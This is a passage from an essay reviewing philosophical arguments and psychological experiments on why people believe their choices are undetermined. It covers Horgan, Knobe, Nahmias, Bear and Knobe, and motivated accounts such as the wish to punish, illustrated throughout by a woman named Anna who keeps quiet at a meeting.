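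Horgan concludes that nobody can experience a movement as her own act and as the effect of her own states at the same time. In his view, experiencing a movement as the effect of a state means experiencing it as bound to happen, given that state. But when people act, they feel that they could refrain, even under threat. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber knows that refusing would be crazy, and he may rightly say that he did not act freely, but he still feels that he could refuse.

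People may then wrongly go from "I can't experience this as both" to "it can't be both". Nobody can see the well-known duck-rabbit drawing as both animals at once, but it is a drawing of both. Similarly, Anna's silence could be both her own act and the effect of her fear of losing a friend. Horgan thinks this faulty inference is especially easy to make for people who confuse not experiencing an act as caused with experiencing it as uncaused.

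Horgan also offers an evolutionary reason why the two kinds of experience should exclude each other. A bear benefits from distinguishing berries, which it can get by moving its body, from a boulder rolling down the mountain, which it can't influence and has to avoid. Experiencing the first as within its power and the second as inevitable helps it survive. It would gain nothing if its experience also required its acts to have no prior causes, so he thinks the experience probably doesn't require this.

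The argument is only suggestive, because evolution can preserve features that bring no benefit of their own. Horgan and Timmons (2022), in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, defend the same conclusion against a rival form of compatibilism, which holds that the experience of freedom is a libertarian illusion but everyday judgements about freedom are not. They argue that compatibilism about both the experience and the judgements fully accommodates what introspection directly reveals.

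Kissel is not convinced that Horgan has explained the belief. People who don't experience the cause of a power cut still assume it had one, and he doesn't see why being *unable* to experience a cause should make a difference. He thinks Horgan's explanation would work only if people believed that they can't experience their choices as caused, and that this inability comes from how they really make choices. It would be surprising if many people believed anything so elaborate.

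Horgan could reply that people need only notice a contrast. They know from winces and bumped arms what it is like when something makes their body move, and their acts feel different. They have no similar contrast between two kinds of power cut. People might naturally, though mistakenly, infer that their acts, unlike winces, lack such causes. This inference would also help to explain the sense that an act comes from oneself and not from a state within oneself.

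The two experiences may not exclude each other. The mother in Pereboom's example seems to have both at once when she grabs her child. Horgan assumes that feeling the influence of a cause means feeling that the result was inevitable. But someone who says "I shouted because I was angry" may have felt the anger driving her and also felt that she could have held back. If so, people can experience an act as caused but not inevitable.

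### Habits, addictions and overwhelming reasons

The three explanations make different predictions about choices less like Anna's, such as habitual ones. Anna locks her front door every morning without thinking about it. If Deery is right, the act should not feel especially open, because no conflict makes her consciously simulate alternatives. Kissel's account also predicts that people will be less inclined to call it undetermined, because she isn't weighing reasons. Horgan's account predicts that it will still feel like something she could refrain from, since it is an act and not a twitch.

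A researcher would have trouble checking this by asking her, because the question "Could you have left the door unlocked?" would prompt her to imagine leaving it unlocked, and that might create the feeling the researcher was trying to detect.

In his addiction example, Kissel compares Teresa with Ashley, a known alcoholic who also takes a beer from the fridge. People explain Ashley's behaviour by her alcoholism, which is a cause but not one of the reasons she weighed, so he expects them to be less likely to think her choice was undetermined.

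Deery's account suggests that Ashley and the people watching her may disagree. The onlookers treat her alcoholism as an influence on her choice. But if she hesitates with her hand on the fridge door, she can imagine closing it, and that future may seem as open to her as silence seemed to Anna. Kissel could agree, since Ashley would then be deliberating.

The accounts also differ about choices where one reason is overwhelming. Kissel thinks people feel less free as the pressure of reasons increases, which would explain why Luther said he could do no other. Kissel doubts the pressure is ever total, because people can nearly always think of another goal that would favour a different act. On Horgan's view, even the man facing the robber feels he could refuse. On Deery's, this should depend on whether refusing occurs to him, and if he hands over the wallet without imagining any alternative, he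 may feel no openness at all.

Campbell's description of temptation fits poorly with Kissel's claim about pressure, because a person's reasons may clearly favour duty while she is certain that she could go either way. Kissel's weaker version fits it better. At the count of three, Anna sees that she ought to keep quiet but still wants to speak, so she can feel that her reasons may not be enough to keep her silent.

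Choices between options that seem equally good are at the other extreme. If reasons-based accounts are right, these choices should seem the least determined, since the reasons don't settle them. But Deery and Nahmias note that some compatibilists think people feel relatively unfree when torn, and freer when they reach a confident decision by deliberating. They cite a 2006 paper by Nahmias and a 2015 paper by Stephan Lau, Anette Hiemisch and Baumeister. Honoria Wells's observers felt uncomfortable when two liquids attracted them equally, which fits this view.

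These observations count against the idea that people feel freest when their reasons are balanced, but they do not refute Kissel's explanation of the belief. A person who can't make up her mind may feel less free because she feels she has little control, and also be more confident that nothing has determined her choice because she feels she could go either way.

No published experiment seems to have tested these predictions directly. Deery can cite evidence that people use causal models in everyday reasoning, but this does not show that the models produce a belief in undetermined choice. Kissel appeals to common sense about addiction and reports no experiment. The existing studies of felt freedom do not test the predictions either, because they did not measure how strongly people's reasons favoured one option or whether people imagined the alternatives.

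In an experiment, some participants could choose between evenly matched options, and others between a clearly better option and a worse one. Half of each group would first spend a minute imagining what would follow from each option, while the other half would choose at once. Everyone would then say whether, with everything the same up to the moment of choice, they could have chosen differently. Kissel's account predicts that more people will say yes when the options are evenly matched. Deery's predicts that more will say yes after imagining the alternatives. If Horgan is right, neither difference should matter much, as long as people experience the choice as something they did.

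## The idea of a self that stands outside causes

Imagined futures and inconclusive reasons may explain why Anna thinks her choice was open, but they don't explain why she thinks she settled it. She could as easily have concluded that her silence was a matter of luck. Another kind of explanation starts from people's idea of what a person is. If Anna already takes a person to be something apart from causes, including the person's own thoughts and feelings, she will assume that nothing determined her silence, without having to discover it. She will assume the same about Mary and her French fries.

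### The queen and her ministers

Knobe's *Free Will and the Scientific Vision* (2014) contrasts two metaphors for the mind. One compares it to software. A program consists of states and processes, and someone who listed them all and then asked where the program was would have misunderstood what a program is. On this view, Anna is her anger, her promise, her love of her friends and everything else that goes on in her mind, and her decision consists in the promise outweighing the anger. Knobe calls this the "scientific vision".

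The other metaphor is a royal court. The ministers each argue for a course of action, and the queen considers their advice and decides. Here Anna's anger and her promise are ministers, and Anna is the queen. She may act on the promise, but the promise doesn't cause her to keep quiet. Knobe calls this the "transcendence vision", because in it the self transcends its own mental states and even the whole causal order. He admits that it looks "a bit spooky" from a scientific point of view, and he defends it only as a description of how people ordinarily understand human action, not as a theory of the mind.

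The transcendence vision, which places the self outside causes, could produce most of the belief in ultimate control. It treats the self as a queen and the influences on her as ministers, who can't force her decisions. Her alternatives are therefore open, and the decision starts with her. If her temper and upbringing influence her only as ministers do, she can overrule them too.

Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, reply that most people have no such theory. They call the ordinary view "theory-lite". People are sure that they make choices and control what they do, but they are relaxed about whether a soul, a brain or something else makes this possible. Learning that solid objects are mostly empty space surprises people, but it doesn't persuade them that solidity is an illusion. Nahmias and Thompson think people would react the same way to learning how choices depend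 on the brain. In their own view, a self does listen to the arguments and decide, as in the court, but it consists of the processes that do the listening and deciding.

### Beliefs that make no difference

Many people make the bypassing mistake of thinking that nobody's wishes would matter in a determined world. In *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, Murray and Nahmias (2012) used this to argue that most people who appear to be incompatibilists are not. In experiments on Universe A, people tended to agree that someone's wants would not affect how they act. Murray and Nahmias used mediation analysis, a statistical method, to argue that descriptions of determinism lead people to the bypassing mistake, which then leads them to deny freedom.

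People could also give the same answers by reasoning in the opposite order. They might first decide that nobody in Universe A is free, and then infer that people's wishes there have no effect on what they do. Statistics on answers given at one sitting can favour one order over the other, but they can't establish which judgment people made first.

Knobe asks why anyone would make the mistake. If a man knows that a house burned down, and then learns that something that happened three days ago completely caused its destruction, he will assume that the fire happened three days ago. He won't conclude that the fire had no effect on the house. If people thought that beliefs and desires ordinarily cause actions, they should reason the same way about Universe A, but they don't. Knobe argues that people think of actions as chosen for reasons, and think that an action chosen for a reason has no cause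 that settles it. When they hear that something completely caused John's order, they infer that he did not order the fries for a reason, and so that his wishes had nothing to do with it.

If this is right, people should make the mistake about actions but not about things they already explain by ordinary causes. Knobe tested this with 41 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. Some rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that what people in Universe A believe and value makes no difference to how they act. Others rated a matching statement about computers' programs and data. Average agreement was 5.4 for people and 3.6 for computers. In a second study, with 40 participants, average agreement was 5.7 that beliefs and values have no effect on actions, and 3.5 that emotions have no effect on facial expressions. People seem to think that in a determined world fear could still make someone grimace,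 but a belief couldn't make her do anything.

The groups were small, and participants were hardly confident that a computer's data would matter, since 3.6 is close to the middle of the scale. But the two studies agree, and both found a large difference.

Nahmias and Thompson explain the difference another way. The usual story contrasts Universe A with Universe B, which differs only in its human decisions. A reader naturally concludes that something is wrong with decisions in Universe A, but has no reason to think the same of its computers. Nahmias and Thompson could not tell whether Knobe's participants had read about Universe B. Knobe mentions giving them only the story about Universe A, and if they read nothing about Universe B, this objection fails.

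They also propose a "causal competition principle", on which people hesitate to hold someone responsible if they think factors other than her reasons fully caused what she did. When a story says that the beginning of the universe caused John's lunch, people see the distant past as an alternative to his reasons and conclude that the past caused his lunch instead. On this account, people can make this mistake without picturing a self outside causes, just by forgetting that the past can work through a person's reasons.

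Gunnar Björnsson and Derk Pereboom suspect that many participants never forgot this. According to Carstensen's dissertation *Freedom and Chance* (2021), they propose that when people say wants have "no effect", they may mean that wants only pass on what earlier causes have already decided, so they don't ultimately make the difference. In a study by Björnsson and Pereboom, most of the people who seemed to make the bypassing mistake agreed with a statement of this milder view. The milder view is not a mistake about determinism, and it is close to the worry that Anna's silence, if determined, didn't really begin with her. A person can have that worry without picturing a queen.

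### A vote that a brain scanner foretold

Nahmias and Thompson wanted a story that rules out a self outside causes but still lets people act for reasons. They asked students at Georgia State University to read about Jill, who agrees to wear a lightweight cap for a month so that neuroscientists can observe all her brain activity. The scientists predict every decision she makes before she is aware of it, including her votes for president and governor. When she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, they predict that too, but they cannot alter anything in her brain.

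Of the 122 students whose answers Nahmias and Thompson analysed, 91% agreed that Jill voted for governor of her own free will, 87% that what she did was up to her, and 85% that she was the cause of how she voted. Only 21% agreed that her reasons had no effect on what she did.

Of the students, 80% said that the scanner could exist in the future, and 66% agreed that it would show that particular brain states cause each decision. If they thought that Jill decides independently of everything going on in her mind and brain, one would expect them to call the scanner impossible or to say that it would show she was not free. When Nahmias and Thompson asked students to explain their answer about whether the scanner was possible, nobody mentioned souls or free will. Those who doubted it mostly mentioned the brain's complexity, the cost, or legal and moral obstacles. The students also did not call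 Jill free in every version of the story. When the scientists secretly altered some of her decisions, 80% said that she lacked free will in those cases.

Knobe once thought that emotion leads people to hold a particular murderer responsible in Universe A, but he now doubts this. A review of 29 studies found that emotionally charged stories had only a small effect, and patients with a form of dementia that dulls emotion gave the same pattern of answers as other people. He now suspects that whenever people read about a particular person, they automatically think of that person as a self outside causes, even when the story is explicitly deterministic. On this view, the students called Jill free because they thought of her as having a transcendent self, despite what the story said.

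This could be true, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. If people deny that a determined person is free, Knobe can say that they think determinism rules out a transcendent self, and if they say she is free, he can say that they imagined one anyway. Nahmias and Thompson suggest a better test, asking people whether Jill's reasons for voting as she did could have been different if all her other beliefs and desires had been the same. They think Knobe should expect people to say yes, but they expect people to say no.

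In a 2007 experiment by Nahmias, Justin Coates and Trevor Kvaran, people read about agents whose actions were fully determined, either by their thoughts, desires and plans or by chemical reactions and neural processes. Participants were more willing to attribute free will and responsibility to the agents when the causes were psychological. This is awkward for the transcendence hypothesis, because a self that stands outside all these causes would be no freer if its thoughts and desires forced it to act than if neural processes did. Knobe might reply that people take "caused by her thoughts" to mean that she acted for reasons.

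### Giving in and holding back

In *What Do People Find Incompatible With Causal Determinism?*, Bear and Knobe (2015) asked what people in Universe A could do, a simpler question than whether they are free. Each participant read about Universe A, without any comparison to Universe B, and rated a single statement, such as "In Universe A, people can fall in love", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Participants saw only one behaviour each, so they could not guess that the researchers wanted to compare behaviours. The first three experiments had 450, 300 and 450 participants, or about 15 for each behaviour.

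| Behaviour | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resist the urge to eat a steak | 2.86 | 2.64 | 2.46 |
| Impulsively shoplift from a convenience store | – | 2.73 | 2.93 |
| Think twice about doing something immoral | 3.69 | 4.07 | 3.33 |
| Skip a party in order to study for an exam | – | 4.20 | 3.13 |
| Leave a long-term spouse unexpectedly for someone else | – | 3.69 | 5.75 |
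| Keep an old promise without really wanting to | – | 5.80 | 4.93 |
| Solve a complicated maths problem | – | 5.27 | 5.93 |
| Buy ice cream because of a craving for it | 5.81 | – | – |
| Continue to use heroin despite trying to stop | – | – | 5.93 |

People tended to say that someone in a determined world could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist the urge to eat a steak. Refusing a steak is ordinary self-control. A man's wish to protect his heart can cause him to refuse, just as hunger can cause him to eat. The participants' answers suggest that many people think refusing, unlike eating, requires a break in causation. If so, they do not distinguish ordinary self-control from ultimate control, at least when they think about temptation.

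This would make the belief in ultimate control easy to acquire and hard to lose. Anna knows that she held her tongue. If she thinks that nobody could resist an impulse in a determined world, she will conclude that her world is not determined and count every temptation she resists as further proof. If someone told her that her choices were determined, she would think they were denying something she had done that morning.

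To find out what sets these behaviours apart, Bear and Knobe had other people rate each one. Behaviours that people attributed to purely physical processes in the brain and body did seem somewhat more possible in a determined world, but this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much control over instinct each behaviour required. It made no difference whether people thought a behaviour unpredictable or uniquely human, or how much reasoning it needed, so people could easily imagine someone doing mathematics in a determined world. In the second experiment, shoplifting on impulse seemed almost as impossible in such a world as refusing a steak, though it needs neither willpower nor good sense.

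Bear and Knobe concluded that people divide behaviour into "active" and "passive". Someone who keeps going to the same boring job is being passive, while someone who breaks off from it, by an effort of will or on a whim, is taking control. In their third experiment, the more a behaviour required people to take the initiative and work against the forces in their minds and surroundings, the less possible it seemed in Universe A (a correlation of −0.44). Inner conflict alone made no clear difference. For example, people had no trouble imagining a heroin user who tries and fails to stop in a determined world. A fourth experiment, in which people rated 54 behaviours, measured the distinction between active and passive in three ways and found a similar correlation of −0.46. The distinction therefore accounts for about a fifth of the differences between behaviours, and most of the rest remains unexplained.

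Bear and Knobe tentatively suggest that people think of desires as forces, but not quite like the forces on a billiard ball. If people knew all the forces on the ball, they could say where it had to go. A person's desires pull her one way, and if she goes that way, people explain her behaviour by the pull. If she does anything else, they think *she* did it, against the pull.

This resembles the court analogy, in which the craving is the loudest minister, and Campbell's argument that a person's strongest desire expresses her whole character, so an effort to oppose it must come from somewhere else. Both ways of thinking count only one side of the struggle as causes. Anna's fear of losing another friend and her habit of counting to ten are also forces in her mind. If she includes them, her silence is also a result of those forces.

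Anna's own case complicates the account. People judged that keeping an old promise unwillingly took a great deal of initiative, so it should have seemed nearly impossible in Universe A, but they said that people there could do it. The ratings of single behaviours are also unreliable, because so few people judged each one. The rating for leaving a spouse went from 3.69 to 5.75 between two experiments that asked the same question. The steak's rating is the exception, since three separate groups gave it the lowest rating of any behaviour in their experiment.

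The wording may have exaggerated the contrast. The ice cream statement said that people's cravings "cause them" to buy the food, which fits well in a universe where everything has a cause, and the first steak statement mentioned willpower. But the later steak statement didn't mention willpower, and people gave it an even lower rating. People also judged that solving a maths problem was possible, though that statement didn't mention causes. Bear and Knobe also considered that people might think some of these things are hard to do in any universe. They asked another 810 people about the actual world, and the difference between active and passive behaviours still mattered after they allowed for this.

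### Whether the answers express a view of persons

In their 2025 exchange, Knobe and Samuel Murray disagreed about whether such extreme and inconsistent answers express a real view of determinism or show that people have no concept of it. Knobe's view was that people think the computer "could still work fine" in a determined universe, but that human action would fall apart. Murray said that people without special training plainly have concepts of love and happiness but may have none of nuclear fission, with socialism somewhere in between. On his reading of the answers, determinism would be like fission, except for people who have taken a philosophy class.

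Knobe thinks that conflicting intuitions also lie behind many other philosophical problems, such as whether it is right to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Nichols (2006), in *Folk intuitions on free will*, had already reported that people treat human agency as undetermined in some contexts and determined in others.

The inconsistency Murray found is a good reason to doubt that people have a worked-out theory. But confusion alone doesn't explain why people give different answers about computers and persons, or about ice cream and steak, since we would expect merely confused people to be confused about all of these. Both sides could be right, because people may have no concept of determinism and still have a picture of persons that they rely on when a researcher gives them an unfamiliar story. A reader who doesn't know what determinism means may take it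 to mean that forces push everyone around, and then ask herself which human actions would still be possible.

### Souls

An obvious source for the idea of a self outside causes is the belief in a soul. Substance dualism is the view that the mind is a different kind of thing from the body, while physicalism is the view that everything is physical. Dualism is popular. Nahmias and Thompson report a survey of 330 people, representative of the American population, in which 82% agreed that each person has a non-physical essence that makes them unique, and 61% agreed that human action can be understood only in terms of souls and minds, not just brains.

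But in the same survey, only 30% agreed that people would lack free will if they turned out to have no souls, and 74% agreed that people could have free will even if scientists discovered all the laws that govern human behaviour. Alfred Mele had participants read that scientists had proved in 2019 that everything is physical and that minds are brains at work. Afterwards, 73% said people could still have free will. So most people who believe in souls don't seem to think their freedom depends on having one.

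Dualists are nevertheless more likely to believe in free will. David Wisniewski, Robert Deutschländer and John-Dylan Haynes surveyed people in Western and Eastern cultures in 2019 and, according to Carstensen, found that belief in dualism predicts belief in free will better than belief or disbelief in determinism does. Among Western participants, stronger belief in determinism went with stronger belief in free will for dualists, but with weaker belief in free will for those who rejected dualism. Among Eastern participants, belief in determinism went with belief in free will whether or not they were dualists.

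These correlations have several possible explanations. A belief in souls may lead people to believe in free will, or people convinced they have free will may conclude that they must be more than their bodies. A religious upbringing could teach both beliefs. It is also unclear what people in such surveys mean by determinism.

Carstensen tried to find out why the two beliefs go together. He surveyed 185 people, including scientists he recruited to get more physicalists, and analysed the answers of 132. They read about a world in which John decides to marry his girlfriend Laura. In one version, everything strictly follows from what happened before. In others, earlier events only partly cause what happens or make it more or less probable. Every version stated that people in this world are not puppets, and that their thoughts, feelings and decisions cause what they do.

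Carstensen then tested for bypassing by asking participants to click on whatever affects what people do in that world. Anyone who clicked on none of *thoughts*, *feelings* and *decisions* had made the mistake, even though they had just read that these do have an effect.

In the determined version, physicalists were less likely than dualists to say that people could have free will, and more likely to make the bypassing mistake. When Carstensen excluded everyone who had misread the determined version, either by making this mistake or by thinking that John could have decided differently, he found no difference between physicalists and dualists. About a third of the remaining participants said that free will was possible in a determined world. He suggests that people who believe in a soul may simply also tend to believe that their thoughts make a difference.

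Only 58 people had read the determined version correctly, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest difference. The scientists may also have differed from the others in more than their view of the mind. Still, the result about bypassing is not what one would expect if a belief in souls lay behind Knobe's findings. He attributes the mistake to the transcendence vision. If that vision came from dualism, dualists should make the mistake most often, but in Carstensen's study physicalists did.

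A soul would not put a person outside causes. If Anna's soul had a fixed nature and acted on it, her silence could be as inevitable as any physical event. The transcendence vision needs a self that stands apart from the causes within its own mind, whatever that mind is made of. Surveys about souls don't measure belief in such a self, and someone could believe in one without believing in a soul, or the other way round.

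### What children say about choice

If people start out with this picture of the self, young children should have it. In 2004 Nichols argued that children think roughly as philosophers who believe in agent causation do, that a person herself causes things, rather than any event or state within her. He relied on children's answers to questions such as whether a girl had to steal a candy bar. Turner and Nahmias (2006), in *Are the folk agent-causationists?*, argued that his data don't support this conclusion.

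The data might not show a belief in agent causation. A child who says that the girl did not have to steal may mean that she would have left the candy alone if she had wanted to, or if she had remembered what her mother told her. Even if the child means that nothing made the theft inevitable, agent causation adds a claim about what settled whether the girl would steal, and the child might never have thought about that.

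Tamar Kushnir, Nadia Chernyak and colleagues asked American children whether people can choose to act against their own desires, a question closer to Anna's situation. Chernyak explained the results in *Study finds perceptions of free will shift with age* (2015), an article in the student newspaper The Brown Daily Herald. Four-year-olds think that someone who sees ice cream and wants it has no choice but to eat it, even if she knows she shouldn't. By six, children no longer always think so, and after that they usually say that people can override their desires. Children's views about morality change in a similar way. At four, they tend to say that they couldn't choose to hurt another person, and by eight they understand that they could.

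Wente, Bridgers and colleagues (2016), in *How Universal Are Free Will Beliefs?*, asked 67 Chinese children aged four and six the same kinds of questions and compared their answers with the American children's. In both countries, older children credited people with more choice than younger children did. This makes it less likely that the belief comes only from American schools or churches, though two countries are a small sample of the world's cultures.

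The four-year-olds' answers are a problem for the idea that people start out believing in a self that can overrule its desires. A child who believed in such a self would presumably say that she could turn down ice cream, but these children seem to think that the strongest desire always wins. They may begin with the scientific vision, or with no vision at all, and come to believe in such a self later. Nichols could reply that a child might think a girl didn't have to steal and still doubt that anyone can go against a strong desire, since the questions are different.

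The change between four and six also has a simpler explanation. Children get much better at controlling their impulses at this age. A child who has begun to control her own, and has seen others do the same, has good evidence that people can refuse ice cream when they want it. Her belief in this ordinary kind of self-control is true. But her answers don't show that she thinks a person could refuse the ice cream with everything else, including their upbringing and their wish to please their mother, exactly the same.

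## Motives for believing in ultimate control

Adults who believe in ultimate control may do so partly because they want it to be real. Wishes often affect beliefs. A mother who hopes that her son is innocent will look harder for flaws in the evidence against him than in the evidence for him.

Anna has several reasons to want ultimate control. After the meeting she is still angry with her colleague, and her anger would seem unfair if he could not have helped insulting her. She is also proud of having kept quiet, and would be less proud if she credited her upbringing. She may also worry about how people would behave if they all stopped believing they could have done otherwise.

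### The wish to punish

In *Twilight of the Idols* (1889), Nietzsche wrote that priests came to think of people as free so that they could judge and punish them. Clark, Luguri and colleagues (2014) tested a modern version of this idea in *Free to punish*. They proposed that people believe in free will partly because they want to hold wrongdoers responsible, and punishment seems justified only if the wrongdoer acted freely.

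In one of their five studies, according to the Yale Daily News, participants who read about a corrupt judge then expressed more belief in human free will in general than those who read about a job search. Another study compared an unemployed man who robbed a home with one who took an aluminium can from a recycling bin. The robbery made readers want more punishment, and the more punishment people wanted, the more they believed in free will.

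Clark and colleagues also emailed psychology students, telling some of them that fellow students had cheated. Those students believed in free will more strongly than the others. In a fourth study, people who had read about immoral behaviour thought less highly of research against free will. In the last study, belief in free will was stronger in countries with more crime and homicide.

Clark reports in *A motivated account of free will belief* that thinking about other people's wrongdoing led participants to attribute more free will to the wrongdoer, while thinking about their own wrongdoing had no such effect. Believing in free will also made people feel less bad about being punitive.

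The comparison of countries is the weakest evidence, because countries with a lot of crime differ from others in many ways. The belief could also make people more willing to punish, rather than the other way round. *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries* favours this reading, since someone convinced that an offender could have acted otherwise will more easily think that he deserves to suffer.

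In *Not so motivated after all?*, Monroe and Ysidron (2021) repeated parts of the original work in three experiments. Considering immoral behaviour did not raise participants' general belief in free will, but it made them attribute more free will to the person who had behaved badly. In a further experiment, people also attributed more free will to someone who did something unusually good, or merely strange. Monroe and Ysidron concluded that a wish to blame isn't needed to explain these judgements. On their account, people expect others to follow norms. When someone breaks one, they infer that he must have strongly wanted to, and they count acting on a strong desire as a sign of free will.

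Clark and colleagues replied in *Motivated Free Will Belief* (2021) with 14 new studies of 4,014 people and a statistical summary of the existing data. Immoral behaviour raised both the free will that people attributed to the wrongdoer (a correlation of 0.25) and their general belief in free will (0.13). The effect on general belief is therefore probably real, but it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in people's answers. However, one story can do little to change a belief held for decades, and a lifetime of wanting to punish people might have a larger effect.

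What people mean by "free will" also matters. *Folk Conceptions of Free Will* (Lam and Yeung, 2025) reviewed 36 studies with 10,176 participants and found that people mostly mean the ability to choose in line with their goals and desires, without coercion and reasonably free from constraints. The evidence on whether they also mean something about determinism was inconclusive. So a participant who affirms free will after reading about the corrupt judge may mean only that judges can refuse bribes, which is a claim about ordinary self-control.

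Clark and colleagues argued that the wish to punish explains why people excuse everyone in a determined universe when asked in general, but blame a particular murderer there. Inarimori, Haruki and Miyazono (2024), in *Folk Intuitions about Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, compared the strength of this wish with the effect of misunderstanding determinism. They analysed answers from 999 of the 1,219 people they recruited in Japan. Everyone learned about a determined universe in which Takashi puts cyanide in his wife's tea so that he can be with another woman. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether he killed her of his own free will and whether he is blameworthy. They also rated two statements about wanting him to be blamed and punished, and eight that tested for two misunderstandings of determinism, bypassing and intrusion.

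The table gives standardised coefficients, which measure how closely each factor goes with the answer when the other factors are held fixed. A negative coefficient means more of the factor goes with less free will or blame.

| Factor | Free will | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to punish | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Bypassing | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Intrusion | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The wish to punish was by far the best predictor of blame. Without it, the researchers' statistical model explained 14% of the differences in blame instead of 46%. Bypassing predicted judgements about free will slightly better than the wish to punish did. The result for blame partly reflects the wording of the questions, because someone who agrees that Takashi is blameworthy is unlikely to deny wanting him to be blamed. Inarimori and colleagues did not try to change how much people wanted to punish, and they acknowledge that judging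 Takashi responsible may have caused the wish to punish him.

Their data also cast doubt on whether wanting to punish leads people to believe in undetermined choice. Participants mostly denied that Takashi could have done anything else (average agreement with the intrusion statements was 2.44), yet on average they blamed him. They could apparently satisfy a wish to punish without imagining that his choice was open. Some of this blame is hard to interpret, since 649 of the 999 participants tended to agree that what Takashi wanted made no difference to what he did.

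### What a ship's captain could have done

People tend to say that a captain who throws cargo overboard to save his sinking ship in a storm could not have done otherwise. If he throws a passenger overboard instead, they say that he could have. According to Clark, observers want to blame the captain who drowns a passenger, so they believe he had an alternative.

*Psychological Freedom, Rationality, and the Naive Theory of Reasoning* (Cusimano, Zorrilla and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference without appealing to such a wish. It suggests that people see reasoning as partly automatic. They think a person can choose whether to think about something and which reasons to consider, but can't override the conclusion she reaches. On this account, the first captain can't reason his way to keeping the cargo because he sees that only losing it will save the ship, but the second could have reasoned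 his way to something better than drowning a passenger.

The six experiments fit this account. Participants thought someone could easily adopt a belief her evidence supported, but couldn't adopt one it contradicted unless she could forget or suppress some of the evidence. They thought much the same about coming to want something she knew would be bad for her.

Cusimano and colleagues think their model replaces the motivated explanations. It explains why people judge some actions freer than others, but it explains less well why reading about a corrupt judge would strengthen anyone's general belief in free will. That effect is small, so the gap may not matter much.

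The model also makes the ordinary view of other people less extreme than the transcendence vision, on which a queen can always overrule her ministers. If Anna's reasons for silence had been overwhelming, the participants would presumably have said that she couldn't reason herself into shouting, but that she could still refuse to think. Cusimano and colleagues did not ask whether people believe that anything determines whether someone starts to think.

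### The wish to be in control

People also want control for themselves. Lam and Yeung cite a review of animal, brain-imaging and patient studies, which suggested that the need to control one's surroundings by choosing may be biological. A person with a strong need for control might find it hard to accept that earlier events determine her choices.

Some researchers have studied what people gain from believing in free will. Lam and Yeung list studies in which people with a stronger belief reported more satisfaction with life, more meaning and more gratitude. These correlations don't show which comes first, and people whose lives are going well have more reason to feel in charge of them. St Quinton says in *The Life Of A Free Will Skeptic Is Still Meaningful And Satisfactory* that sceptics can have both meaning and satisfaction.

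In experiments that the American psychologist Elizabeth Seto describes in *Belief in Free Will* (2026), participants chose three statements about free will from a list of ten. Half wrote about how the statements were true in their own lives, and the others about how they were false. Those who wrote that the statements were false felt more alienated from themselves and, in another study, less authentic when making moral decisions. But describing times when you had no control is gloomy, and that could have these effects without changing anyone's view of what settles their choices. Seto also deliberately left out determinism, so her results concern the ordinary sense of being in charge.

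If people need to believe in their own control, we would expect them to resist evidence against it. Murray and Nadelhoffer looked for this resistance in three studies with 1,516 people, reported in *Not what I expected!*. In the first study, participants read about John, who took part in a psychology experiment. In one version, he cheated at a word game after the experimenters flashed hints about achievement too quickly for him to notice. In the other, he found a coin in a phone booth and then helped a stranger pick up her papers. Participants rated how much control they had over their own thoughts and actions, how much the results surprised them, and whether John had free will and deserved blame or praise.

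People who felt more in control were more surprised. But the more surprised people were, the less free will they attributed to John, although they held him more responsible. They also tended to think the research was reliable. Murray and Nadelhoffer infer that people defend the idea of responsibility but are willing to give up free will. Murray and Nadelhoffer found this pattern only after the analysis they had planned for their third study failed, and judging John is not the same as judging oneself. Even so, a strong wish for control should have produced more resistance.

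Pronin and Kugler (2010), in *People believe they have more free will than others*, compared people's views of themselves with their views of their peers. In the first of four experiments, participants thought their own pasts and futures were less predictable than their peers'. In two more, they thought their own futures held more possible paths, including bad ones, than their peers' did. In the last, they expected intentions and desires to drive their own behaviour more than their peers', and personality and history to drive it less.

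People did not keep the good paths for themselves, as we would expect if the motive were flattery. Pronin and Kugler suggested instead that the belief arises because people give great weight to their own introspection and none to other people's. Anna, for example, knows what she nearly said to her colleague but sees only what he did say, so she may suppose that he is simply rude. Pronin and Kugler added that the resulting conviction is ["likely to be liberating"].

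In *Do People Believe They Are Less Predictable Than Others?*, Chandrashekar, Permut and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment three times. People again judged themselves less predictable than others, but the difference was only about a third as large as in the original. In the largest study, 424 people rated the predictability of either themselves or someone close to them on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 3.27 for themselves and 3.58 for the other person. Another 434 people rated both, and both averages were 3.44.

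Chandrashekar and colleagues reason that a wish to be freer than others should still affect people's ratings when they compare themselves with others directly. A bias due to neglect, however, can disappear once people notice that they are treating two similar cases differently. This is fair evidence against a motive, though some people may have been embarrassed to rate themselves higher when the comparison was obvious. It is also unclear whether people want to be unpredictable, since Anna's friends value her for predictably keeping her promises.

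### The wish to choose oneself

The wishes to punish and to be in control don't explain why anyone would want independence from their own character. Anna could blame her colleague and run her own life even if her character came from her upbringing. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the American philosopher Thomas Nagel thought that this wish comes from an ability everybody uses.

When Anna notices her anger, she stops simply being angry and asks whether she should act on it. She can also ask why a promise she made out of fear of losing friends should guide her, and even why friends should matter so much to her. Each time, something that seemed part of her becomes one more influence, which she might accept or reject.

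Nagel argued that this stepping back has no natural end. If Anna is freer for having stepped back from her anger, she would seem to be freer still if she stepped back from everything else. To be completely free in this way, she would have to choose everything about herself from the outside, including the principles by which she chooses. Nagel described this as "creating ourselves from nothing, so to speak", and thought it made no sense because "in order to do anything we must already be something".

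On this view, the wish for ultimate control grows out of ordinary self-control. Reflecting on one's motives would be enough to produce it, even in someone who is neither vain nor vindictive. Nagel did not think indeterminism would satisfy the wish either. Seen from outside, Anna's silence is an event in the world like any other, whether earlier events determined it or left it to chance.

Even if Nagel describes the wish correctly, it may rest on a mistake. Anna could step back from her anger because she had her promise to judge it by, and she could judge the promise by her love of her friends. If she stepped back from everything, she would have nothing left to judge by, and no reason to prefer silence to shouting. Nagel thought that people could step back part of the way, for example by giving their future desires the same weight as their present ones. But he also admitted that he changed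 his mind about free will every time he thought about it.

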